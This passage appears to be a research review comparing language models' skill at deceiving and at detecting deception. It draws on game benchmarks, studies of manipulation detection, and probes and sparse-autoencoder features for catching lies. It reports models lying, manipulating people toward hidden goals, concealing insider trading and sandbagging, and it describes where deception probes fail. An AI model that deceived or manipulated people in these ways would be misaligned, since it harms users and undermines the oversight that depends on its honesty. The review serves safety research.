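Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, designed a game without these side routes. Mini-Mafia has four players: a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. On the first night the mafioso always kills a villager, and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and then vote. Since the detective and the mafioso normally vote against each other, the remaining villager decides the game by choosing whom to believe. The researchers model the chance p that the mafioso wins as

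ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d),

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is the villager's skill at detection. If the detective is one unit more convincing than the mafioso, so that m − d = −1, the mafioso wins 50% of games against a villager with v = 0, 27% with v = 1 and 12% with v = 2.

Over 14,000 games with ten models, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6%, about the same as guessing and worse than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Once players couldn't win by doing chores, detection differed widely between models, but the differences didn't follow the models' size or general ability.

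However, v measures how strongly a villager follows the better case, which isn't quite the same as detecting lies. If the mafioso is the more convincing speaker, a higher v makes the villager lose more often. Votes also may not reflect what a model recognizes. In one published game, the detective, Diana, accuses Bob. Claude Sonnet 4 replies that it is leaning towards believing Diana, then votes to arrest her. Similarly, the models in Robinson and colleagues' experiment rated malicious advice as bad and followed it anyway. Votes also depended on irrelevant details, with detectives doing 7 percentage points better when they spoke last.

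### Spotting single lies

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) scored individual statements in Werewolf as well as whole games. Each game has two werewolves, four villagers, a seer who can check one player's role each night, and a doctor who can protect one player. After each statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive, and the other players record whether they think it was. According to the paper's summary, which covers 100 games and 7,320 statements, werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns. The other players were right in 71–73% of their accusations (precision) and in 52% of all their verdicts (accuracy).

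The players barely distinguished deceptive statements from honest ones. They flagged 48% of deceptive statements, and their precision of 72% and accuracy of 52% imply that they also flagged about 40% of honest ones. Their suspicion scores had AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.58. The high precision mostly reflects how common deception was, rather than caution in making accusations. The paper reports that 69% of the statements were deceptive, close to the 68% implied by the other figures, so random accusations would have been right almost 70% of the time. A player who called every statement deceptive would also have had an accuracy of nearly 70%, well above the players' 52%.

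The labels are doubtful as well. Villagers marked 107 of their own 150 statements as deceptive (71%), and werewolves marked 56 of 74 (76%). When Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had GPT-4o-mini grade the moves in Among Us, crewmates almost never lied. The villagers in WOLF probably counted caution and omission as deception, so a player who trusted them was marked wrong. The werewolves' 76% is also hard to reconcile with the 31% in the summary, and this breakdown covers only 324 statements. WOLF is weak evidence that models cannot catch lies, because it is often unclear whether the statements labeled deceptive were lies.

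In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided self-labelling by using the players' roles as labels. They collected 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by 12 models. Five other models then read single statements, half by ordinary wolves and half by ordinary villagers. After seeing two examples of each, they identified the speaker's side correctly 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so a single statement carries some information about the speaker's side even out of context.

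That information may not be about lying, though. Wolves often tell the truth, and villagers can be wrong. A simple classifier based on patterns of text characters could tell ordinary villagers from honest players with special roles, such as the seer, with almost 90% accuracy. It was picking up on what players in different roles talk about, and a judge that identifies wolves may be doing the same.

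Comparisons with people have a similar problem. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of Mafia games and name the two mafia players. It got at least one right in 52% of transcripts from 35 games played by GPT-4o and in 59% of those from 28 games played by people. The researchers infer that GPT-4o deceives better than people do. But the human games had slightly fewer players, so guessing would have scored 40% on the human games and 38% on the GPT-4o games. Adjusting for this reduces the gap from 6 percentage points to about 4, which could easily be chance with so few games. GPT-4o's messages also averaged 110 words and the people's 6, so GPT-4-Turbo was judging very different material.

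### Does the text contain enough cues?

Poor detection can mean that a model misses the evidence of lying or that there is none. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) tried to find out which by separating lies from factual errors. They asked people to write persuasive arguments for claims such as "eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion", and recorded whether the writers believed them. Following the traditional definition of lying, they counted an argument as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the claim, whether or not the claim was true. They called the resulting collections, two in German and one in English, DEFABEL.

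Some detectors did well on older collections of lies, but all of them fell to near chance on DEFABEL. The researchers tried classifiers based on linguistic features, smaller language models trained for the task, and large language models that were only prompted. The large models called most arguments truthful, and bigger ones had the same bias. When told to reason step by step, they leaned towards "deceptive" instead. In their explanations, the models treated correct facts and personal opinions as signs of honesty. These signs work for many ordinary lies, but DEFABEL includes true claims made by people who didn't believe them.

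Velutharambath and colleagues blame the lack of cues, not the models. They checked the features that psychologists associate with lying, such as vaguer wording and fewer uses of "I", and found almost no correlation with deception in any of the three collections. If people write the same arguments for a claim whether or not they believe it, a reader can't identify the liars from the text, just as a reader can't tell from the wording of the sofa message whether the shop is honest. However, the writers had little at stake and were arguing about general facts, so there may be more cues when someone has to invent an alibi.

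The wider literature also suggests a limit on how accurately lies can be detected from text. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combines the results of 3,653 classifiers from 25 years of research. Their average accuracy was 74.4% when half the texts were lies. Methods in which people code statements by hand reach about 70%. After adjustment for other differences between studies, large language models scored 79% and simple statistical classifiers 80%. Since the more capable models did no better, the limit seems to come from a shortage of cues in the texts rather than from weak models.

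Bad labels could produce the same ceiling. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, and many relied on someone's guess about who was lying. Suppose a detector is right 85% of the time, but 15% of the labels are wrong at random. The detector agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5% of cases, so it would seem to be stuck at the ceiling. Scores can also be too high. The adjusted accuracy was 81% when researchers tested classifiers on held-out parts of the dataset they had trained them on, and 76% on a different dataset.

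Players in a game can compare a claim with the votes, the deaths and what other players say. GPT-4-Turbo named at least one mafia player in 31% of GPT-4o's games after reading only the first day, and in 69% after reading three days. In Mini-Mafia, all the villagers get the same kind of evidence, and Grok 3 Mini's score of 86% shows that this evidence is usually enough. So Claude Sonnet 4's near-chance score must be due to the model, whether it failed to recognize the lie or failed to act on what it recognized. When models fail on isolated texts like those in DEFABEL, the more likely explanation is that the texts lack cues.

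### Do newer models show the same asymmetry?

The idea that deception improves faster than detection predates the Among Us study. O'Gara (2023) had language models play *Hoodwinked*, a game in which players are locked in a house and must find a key while one of them, the killer, tries to murder the rest. After each murder, the survivors talk and vote on whom to banish. The more advanced model was the better killer in 18 of 24 comparisons among four OpenAI models of the time. It was just as likely to kill in front of a witness, and its advantage came mainly from the votes of players who had seen nothing and had to rely on the discussion. O'Gara took this as a sign that more capable models lie more effectively.

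In O'Gara's results, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than two versions of the older GPT-3 at both avoiding detection as killers and catching killers. Averaged over all opponents, they were voted out in 30% of their games as killers, compared with 57% for the GPT-3 models. As innocents, they voted the killer out in 55% of games, compared with 32%. The claim that only deception improves therefore did not fit these models either, though they are long obsolete.

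In 2025, GPT-5 did very well on both sides of a Werewolf tournament. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* says that each pair of seven models played ten matches. GPT-5 won 96.7% of the time, according to The Decoder, which would be 58 of its 60 matches. If it played half of them as a villager, it must have won at least 28 of those 30. As a werewolf, it manipulated the others 93% of the time on each of the first two days. Gemini 2.5 Pro excelled as a villager but was less successful at manipulation, with a rate that fell from 60% on the first day to 44% on the second. This is the reverse of the pattern in Among Us.

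The most useful recent figures come from Clocktower Radio, a website on which models play Blood on the Clocktower, a more complex relative of Werewolf. Two models play each match twice, swapping the good and the evil side in between. Since one model controls a whole side, its skill isn't diluted by teammates, as it was in Among Us. The leaderboard has 25 entries, with models up to the spring of 2026. Some of them are:

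| Model | Wins as good | Wins as evil |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% | 37% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 16% | 19% |

Across all 25 entries, models that win more as liars generally also win more against liars (r = 0.76, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9). Win rates against liars vary more between models than win rates as liars, so there is no sign that detection has stagnated.

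The same leaderboard allows a direct check on whether reasoning helps only with deception, because five models appear at two levels of reasoning. For four of them, more reasoning went with more wins on both sides, and for the fifth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with fewer on both. On average the good side gained 10 percentage points and the evil side 9. With 29 to 96 matches per entry, the individual differences are noisy, but they give no support to the idea that reasoning favours deception. In a different game, it didn't help deceivers at all. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* had models play Secret Hitler, where a hidden group of fascists tries to take over a parliament. Prompting the models to reason step by step brought no improvement, and the win rates of the fascist roles fell by up to 23.2%. (Such a prompt is not the same as training a model to reason.)

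General capability could explain the whole Clocktower correlation, since both sides must track complicated rules and a long conversation. Exceptions such as DeepSeek V3.2 are more informative. It won 11 of its 30 games as evil, close to that side's average of 40%, but only 4 of 30 as good, where the average was 60%. It may lie passably but catch lies poorly. It may equally have trouble combining the clues from the good players' special abilities, which depends more on logic than on spotting deception.

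On the evidence up to spring 2026, the asymmetry seen in Among Us has not persisted. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but there seem to be no published game results that score them on both lying and catching lies.

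## How do the two abilities compare for persuasion tactics and threats?

The rules of Werewolf determine who has a reason to lie, but people have to judge whether a politician's warning is a fair argument or an appeal to fear, or whether a friend's complaint is a guilt trip. Researchers who study such tactics usually measure recognition by comparing a model's labels with those of human annotators. They measure production by having a judge rate the model's messages, or by checking whether the messages change what people believe or do. Most studies measure only one of the two abilities.

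### Loaded language and straw men

The usual score for recognition is F1, which combines precision (the share of accusations that are right) with recall (the share of real cases that the detector catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A detector that catches half of all guilt trips and is right 80% of the time when it flags one has an F1 of 0.62. Unlike AUROC, F1 has no fixed score for guessing. A detector that flags every text gets 0.67 if half the texts contain the tactic, but 0.18 if only one in ten does.

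Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, labelled 25 techniques in Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and in Russian posts on Telegram. Not all of these are manipulative, since an appeal to values, for example, can be perfectly honest. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to name the technique in a fragment of text from its sequences of three to five characters. Some of its F1 scores were:

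| Technique | Bulgarian | Polish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Name-calling | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| False dilemma | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Straw man | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Loaded language is emotionally charged wording, and a single word such as "traitors" can be enough to identify it. A straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's position that is easier to attack. Readers can recognize one only if they know what the opponent really said, perhaps much earlier in the debate. The classifier received only the fragment, so it had little chance of recognizing a straw man. Straw men were also among the hardest techniques for the human annotators.

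Straw men are also rare, which lowers F1. Of the 3,068 Bulgarian fragments, 363 contain loaded language and 54 contain a straw man. A detector that caught 70% of each and wrongly flagged 5% of the other fragments would score 0.68 for loaded language and 0.31 for straw men, despite being equally good at both. The classifier's actual gap is much larger. It also had fewer straw men to learn from, but the number of examples doesn't explain everything. In Bulgarian it scored 0.59 on 123 cases of repetition, which can be seen in the characters of the text, and only 0.14 on 145 cases of vagueness or confusion.

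Piskorski and colleagues tested large language models on only six broad groups of techniques. The five models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had F1 scores of 0.33 to 0.50 for manipulative wording, which includes loaded language, and 0.08 to 0.28 for distraction, which includes straw men. The simple classifier showed the same pattern, but the models also judged one sentence at a time.

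A model asked to write a straw man normally gets the opponent's position, which it doesn't see when it labels an isolated sentence. If we compared its performance on these two tasks, it would seem better at producing straw men than at recognizing them, but it would have had more information when writing.

### Do models mistake rudeness for manipulation?

Conversations give a detector more context than single sentences do. For *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 4,000 dialogues from film scripts. Three annotators read each one and decided whether a character was using language to control another's psychological state or perception for their own benefit. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.596.

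To find suitable dialogues in the scripts, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo flag manipulative ones. They checked 1,378 of these and agreed with only 464, or 34%. Dartmouth's account of the research, *Can Large Language Models Identify Manipulative Language?* (2024), says that the models, especially smaller ones, tended to mistake general toxicity and foul language for manipulation. This is another reason to be wary of using insults as a proxy for manipulation. Training the models further on existing collections of toxic language didn't help. The models also missed some manipulation, and Wang and colleagues' paper opens with a manipulative dialogue that GPT-4 failed to flag.

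Later work suggests that the prompt strongly affects how well models recognize manipulation. Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-PERCEPT*, had GPT-4o name the techniques used in the MentalManip dialogues, which is harder than answering yes or no. Its accuracy was 11% with a plain prompt and 45% with a prompt that made it list what each person said and did before inferring their attitudes. On dialogues from the reality show *Survivor*, accuracy rose from 27% to 42%. These figures are rough, because some of the paper's F1 scores are higher than its precision and recall should allow. *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting* similarly reports that models miss fewer manipulative dialogues when they first consider what each speaker intends.

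Training on examples of manipulation also improves detection, unlike training on toxic language. In *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on examples and explanations from a stronger model, and report a 27.3% higher F1 than the best alternative. They also collected 5,000 dialogues from ordinary web videos, since films may not reflect how people manipulate each other in real life. There seem to be no published scores for the leading models of 2026 on either collection.

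### Judging the text or measuring its effect

The cheapest way to measure production is to have one model manipulate another while a third scores the conversation. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 conversations each, on subjects such as shopping and career choices. GPT-4o played the user, and the tested model had a private instruction setting its main objective. A version of GPT-4o then rated each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics, including false urgency and emotional blackmail, for a maximum total of 150.

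Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged more than 30 points, significantly more than the other nine models. All four rank high on a public leaderboard of general ability. GPT-5.4 also ranks high but scored lower on manipulation, which Yue and colleagues see as a sign that training can separate capability from manipulative behaviour. However, the scores measure how often and how strongly models manipulate under these instructions, so GPT-5.4 might manipulate just as well as the others if asked to.

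These scores also depend on how well GPT-4o recognizes manipulation and how realistically it plays a person. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often with simulated people than with real ones.

Their own study measured effects on 10,101 people, of whom 3,590 were in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. The participants considered a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement, and rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. For half of these conversations, its instructions also told it to use manipulative cues. Afterwards everyone rated their opinion again and had the chance to act on it. They could, for example, sign a petition, or put some of their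 bonus into a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. (The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained at the end.)

Gemini was most effective in finance, less so in public policy and least in health. In health, the version with only a hidden goal strengthened existing opinions less often than the cards did. The health cards claimed to be reviews from a focus group, which may have made them unusually convincing. Results for participants in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons.

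Telling the model to use manipulative cues did little to make it more effective, which suggests that the cues may not have been what changed people's minds. In public policy, the only topic where the researchers counted cues, the instruction more than tripled the share of replies with a cue but made no significant difference to participants' beliefs or actions. In finance, the instruction made the model more effective only at strengthening opinions that people already leaned towards.

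Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other people or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings. These correlations don't show that the cues caused the difference, since a model may appeal to guilt because the other person is already resisting. The measure also includes changes of mind due to honest arguments. So the study shows that Gemini can persuade people and can write manipulative messages, but not that the manipulation persuaded them.

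### Is subtle machine persuasion harder to detect?

In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) built a collection called Persuaficial to test detectors on machine-written persuasion. They started with human-written persuasive texts from news articles, diplomats' posts and a Reddit debating forum. Four models then paraphrased each text, made its persuasion subtler or stronger, or wrote a new persuasive text from a neutral summary. This produced about 65,000 texts in six languages. The same four models also served as detectors.

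On the English texts, paraphrasing hardly affected detection, with F1 falling by an average of 0.67% compared with the human originals. It rose by 5.33% when the persuasion was stronger and by 9.75% on texts written from a summary, but fell by 20.42% when the persuasion was subtler. The pattern was the same in the five other languages.

F1 hides how differently the detectors behaved. Each test contained 500 persuasive texts and always the same 500 non-persuasive ones, which makes it possible to work out the underlying rates. On texts that models wrote from summaries of news articles, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 of 0.8117 whichever model was the writer, so it almost certainly caught all 500. In that case

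F1 = 1000 / (1000 + false alarms),

which gives 232 false alarms, or 46% of the non-persuasive texts. With the number of false alarms known, the other F1 scores reveal how many texts each detector caught. For the news articles, this works out as:

| Detector | False alarms | Human texts caught | Subtle rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23% | 72% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 77% | 38% |
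| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 81% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 89% | 71% |

GPT-4.1 Mini detected persuasion in less than half as many subtle rewrites as human originals, and it flagged the rewrites only slightly more often than texts with no persuasion. The prompt may have exaggerated the drop, because it instructed detectors to be very conservative and answer "No" when unsure.

Subtle machine persuasion is therefore harder to detect than the human persuasion in these collections. But the people who wrote the originals weren't trying to evade a detector, and Modzelewski and colleagues didn't ask anyone to rewrite them subtly by hand. Since paraphrases were about as easy to detect as the originals, the subtlety probably matters more than whether a person or a model wrote the text.

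The same models wrote the texts and tried to detect persuasion in them, which allows a small comparison of the two abilities. Averaged over the three English sources, Gemma's subtle rewrites were the hardest to detect (a mean F1 of 0.53), followed by GPT-4.1 Mini's (0.57) and Llama's and Gemini's (both 0.59). Gemini (0.65) and Gemma (0.64) were the best at detecting subtle rewrites, ahead of Llama (0.53) and GPT-4.1 Mini (0.46). Gemma therefore did well at both tasks, while GPT-4.1 Mini was second best at hiding persuasion but worst at detecting it.

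This is only weak evidence that the abilities are separable, because there were just four models and the differences between the writers were so small. A rewrite can also escape detection because the model has removed the persuasion. Annotators checked 400 of the generated texts and found nearly all of them persuasive, but nobody measured the texts' effect on readers.

### Threats and blackmail

These studies provide little evidence on threats. None of the 25 techniques in the Slavic corpus is a threat. The closest is the appeal to fear, which the simple classifier rarely identified. Wang and colleagues point out that intimidation often counts as toxic speech, so tools for detecting toxicity may catch the cruder threats. These tools would be more likely to miss "It would be a shame if your employer saw those photos", which contains no rude words and is a threat only because of what the speaker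 could do.

Producing threats is harder to study than recognizing them, because researchers can't ethically threaten participants to see whether they give in. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) avoided explicit threats and severe coercion in *The Hidden Puppet Master* for this reason. Yue and colleagues could include emotional blackmail because their user was simulated, but it was uncommon, averaging less than 1 point out of 10.

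The simulated user resisted less when models used more emotional blackmail (r = −0.81 across 65 combinations of model and conversation type). However, resistance also fell as the total manipulation score rose (r = −0.89), so other tactics used alongside the blackmail may explain the lower resistance. Emotional blackmail also differs from extortion. None of these studies measures both how well a model recognizes threats and how well the same model makes them.

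### What would a fair comparison need?

Recognition and production scores measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show which ability is stronger. An F1 of 0.6 on a recognition test measures agreement with annotators about other people's texts. Production is scored by the share of participants who change their minds, which depends on the topic, the country and how firmly they held their opinion. A false deadline in a sofa sale can be obviously manipulative and still fail because the customer doesn't want a sofa, and a subtler message can succeed without an annotator noticing anything wrong.

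Shen and colleagues' experiment shows that these two standards can give very different results. GPT-4o gave 1,035 people advice on everyday questions such as whether to start investing. In some conversations it had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. GPT-4o then read the same conversations and looked for manipulation using prompts from earlier studies. Its verdicts with the MentalManip prompt did not correlate with how much people's beliefs had changed (r = −0.022). Of the nine measures tested, only a general rating of persuasiveness had a significant correlation with belief change, and it was weak (0.137).

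Detecting a tactic and predicting its effect are different tasks, as Shen and colleagues stress, so this result doesn't mean that GPT-4o failed to recognize its own manipulation. A better test of recognition would compare the verdicts with the instructions GPT-4o had received in each conversation.

Four models that had to predict the change in belief seemed to do better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. But the models saw each person's first rating and predicted the final one, and the researchers then subtracted the first rating from both the predicted and the actual final rating. People who start near the top of a scale have more room to fall, so even guessing the same final rating for everyone would produce predicted changes that correlate with the actual ones. If first and final ratings vary equally and correlate at 0.6 (an invented figure), that guess gives r = √((1 − 0.6)/2) = 0.45.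 GPT-4o's typical error was 20 points, while the actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22, so it did little better than predicting the average change every time.

Picking out successful persuasion is difficult in other settings too. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), the small model Llama 3.1 8B read paraphrases of two arguments from a debating forum and had to choose the one that had changed the original poster's mind. It chose correctly 53% of the time, close to chance.

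A fair comparison would test the same models on the same tactics with the same audience. Each model would write a message using a given tactic, such as a false deadline in a sofa sale, and an honest message of similar length for the same situation. People would read the messages and make a real choice, and the difference in their choices between the two versions would measure how much the manipulation added. Each model would then judge messages by other writers, with the same background information the writers had. Wherever possible, the correct labels would come from facts, such as the sofa's price the next day. Guilt trips and other tactics without a factual test would need annotators, preferably from the same population as the readers.

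Each existing study lacks part of what this comparison needs. Persuaficial uses the same models for both abilities but doesn't measure influence on readers. Shen and colleagues measured influence but used one main persuader model, and Yue and colleagues tested 13 models on production alone. Comparing models' rankings on the two abilities would avoid the problem of different units but would require many models. With 13 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.82, which is consistent with anything from no relationship to a very strong one.

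## Does the same internal signal appear when a model reads deception and when it deceives?

Win rates and labelling scores measure how well a model lies and detects lies, but not whether it uses the same internal signals for both. Probes can help answer this, but researchers have mostly used them to study lies and concealment, not guilt trips or threats. Most of these experiments also compare different ways a model itself deceives, and only a few provide evidence about what happens inside a model when it reads someone else's lie.

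### Training a probe on honest and dishonest instructions

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a recipe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025:

1. Collect about 200 simple statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Insert each statement twice as the model's reply, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "a deceptive person".
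3. Record the activations at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five, and average them.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which turns the score w·h + b into a probability, to predict which instruction the model received.

Leaving out the last five tokens keeps the probe from learning whether the statement is true. A reply cut off at "The blue whale is the" is the same after both instructions and could still end truthfully or falsely. The researchers supply the replies, so the model never generates a lie itself during the probe's training. It processes the supplied text as its own reply, which is somewhere between reading and writing.

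The label records only which instruction the model received. After the deceptive instruction, the context mentions deception, the model has a part to play, a falsehood is likely to follow, and the model may in some sense intend to mislead. A probe that detected any one of these would do equally well on the training data. Finding out which one it detects requires new situations where only some of them are present, such as a joke that is false but deceives nobody.

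Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, works out how often the label matches actual lying. If a model lies in a share d₁ of its replies under the honest instruction and d₂ under the deceptive one, and both instructions are equally common, the label is right in a share

½ × [(1 − d₁) + d₂]

of cases. For a model that lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 80% of the time when told to deceive, that is 87.5%.

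Jayabahu also tested such probes on inserted replies that gave no answer and so contained no lie. The probes still identified which instruction the model had received. In another test, the model always received the deceptive instruction, and Jayabahu measured how well the probes separated the replies in which it lied from those in which it didn't. In the two test sets with enough examples of both kinds, the AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080. A probe that is excellent at detecting an instruction to lie can therefore still be unreliable at detecting lies.

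### From simple lies to strategic ones

Probes of this kind can still work on data very different from their training data. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the original probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test (sandbagging). None of the training statements were about trading or tests, so these situations must share some signal with the instruction to lie about whales.

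The transfer seems to depend on the model. The original probe used activations from Llama 3.3 70B. When Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to the much smaller Gemma 2 9B, the resulting probe had an AUROC of 0.518 on sandbagging, close to chance.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained similar probes on Phi-4 and applied them to its play in Among Us, where impostors deceive the crewmates. Using labels from GPT-4o-mini, they found an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. But the deception label was nearly the same as the impostor label, and every impostor's prompt states that role. A probe that detected only the model's role would have scored about as well. It would also have done slightly worse on lying than on deception, as these did, because impostors sometimes tell the truth. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the probes might work for such uninteresting reasons.

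The AUROC stayed above 0.95 when the probes used activations from only the deceptive statement, not the reasoning before it. This doesn't rule out the role explanation, because those activations also contain information from the prompt.

Crewmates read the impostors' lies during meetings, yet the probes scored crewmates much lower than impostors. So the signal probably isn't just a reaction to lies in the context. A more direct test would compare a crewmate's score after reading a lie with its score after reading a true statement.

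Without an instruction to be dishonest, the same probes did not transfer to TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions with true and false answers. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a model is still trying to answer truthfully even when someone inserts a false answer into its reply. If so, falsehood alone does not produce the signal, which is consistent with the recipe's cutting off the end of each statement.

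### Features for discussing and enacting deception

A sparse autoencoder gives a more detailed view of the activations than a single probe. It approximates each activation list h as a sum,

h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where c is a constant list, each d is a fixed direction, and each f says how strongly that direction is present. There are often tens of thousands of directions, but nearly all the f values are zero for any given token. Each direction is an SAE feature. A language model usually writes its label after reading the texts that activate it most.

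Golechha and Garriga-Alonso took the features that best separated honest from dishonest answers to factual questions, and checked how well each one distinguished impostors from crewmates. Four of the ten were:

| Feature label | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
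| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

The last feature's AUROC of 0.182 is well below the 0.5 expected from chance because the feature was usually more active in crewmates than in impostors. Reversing its scores would therefore make it a useful detector, with an AUROC of 1 − 0.182 = 0.818, nearly as good as the feature for acts of deception.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this feature may respond when someone analyses deception, whereas the feature for acts of deception responds when the model deceives. This explanation is plausible because crewmates spend their meetings asking who is lying. If so, one component is more active when the model suspects others and another is more active when it deceives them. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that recognition and production have separate signals.

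This is still weak evidence, because the comparison rests on a couple of features in a single game, and impostors and crewmates differ in much more than deception. The feature for discussing manipulation was also somewhat more active in impostors, when it should have been more active in crewmates if this account were right.

The features detected deception, but steering with them didn't reduce it. When Golechha and Garriga-Alonso steered Llama 3.3 70B with the best ones, weak steering didn't change how impostors played, and stronger steering made them hallucinate.

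The labels given to features may also be misleading. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues gave models the role of a faction's secret leader in a game and had the other players demand to know their allegiance. All 38 models lied at least once. In Gemma, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, and only one feature, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. Steering Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 features related to deception didn't stop it from lying, although the same tool could stop it from mentioning bananas.

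A feature that language models label "deception" may respond mostly to text about deception, such as a story of betrayal. That would explain why it is inactive when a model itself lies, and it would fit the idea of separate signals. But the labels could also be wrong, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call their results preliminary, with between 2 and 30 trials per model. Steering does not always fail, either. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) reports 112 features that could flip a model between hiding and revealing a secret, though they were selected for that effect.

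DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with unlabelled features in an insider-trading scenario, where the overall pattern of activity separated replies that carried out the trade from refusals. But in the smaller of the two models, the features that differed most had labels such as "Trade execution code patterns". Those features may only reflect whether a reply contains a trade.

### False alarms on jokes and rehearsals

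Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested what probes detect by giving them replies that resemble deception but are honest. They used two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes for Llama 3.3 70B. One came from paired instructions like those about the whale, and the other from role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. Since none of the replies was meant to fool anyone, every alarm was a false one:

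| Task | Paired-instruction probe | Role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only", reciting a lie as an actor | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Translating or paraphrasing a lie | below 36% | below 36% |

Translating a lie is the task most like recognition, because the model has to understand someone else's lie. In the published example, an employee pretends to be ill to get a day off, and the model translates the excuse into Spanish. Most such translations didn't set off either probe, so a lie in the text isn't enough to trigger the signal.

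Reciting a lie set off both probes almost every time, even though someone else had again supplied the words. In the example, the model plays a student who gives a teacher a made-up excuse. The result may differ from translation because the model takes on the liar's role. If so, the signal has more to do with what the model is doing than with what it is reading, but the model may be acting rather than deceiving.

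The paired-instruction probe hardly ever flagged replies in which a peasant sincerely says something false, such as that the human eye can see evil spirits. It did flag sarcasm, which is not a lie by the traditional definition, and wrong answers given as a game. In both cases, the speaker knows that the statement is false. This pattern suggests that the probe detects pretending, or knowingly saying something false, whether or not anyone is supposed to believe it.

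Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes don't detect the intent to deceive. They caution that the result covers two probes on one model and may not hold for others. Probes can also respond differently to text researchers supply than to text the model writes.

### One deception signal or many?

Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard paired-instruction probe on ten collections of honest and deceptive replies by Gemma 2 9B. Its AUROC averaged 0.689. The highest score was 0.984, on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie, and the lowest was 0.374, on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs.

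The researchers then wrote a different pair of instructions for each of 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, bluffing and white lies, and trained a probe on each pair. The choice of instructions explained about 71% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the choice of statements the model processed, such as facts about whales or about history, explained 2.5%.

Natarajan and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.721 when they chose one probe in advance for all ten collections, and 0.797 when they used the best of the 16 probes for each collection. On the difficult part of MASK, a probe for lying under pressure raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697.

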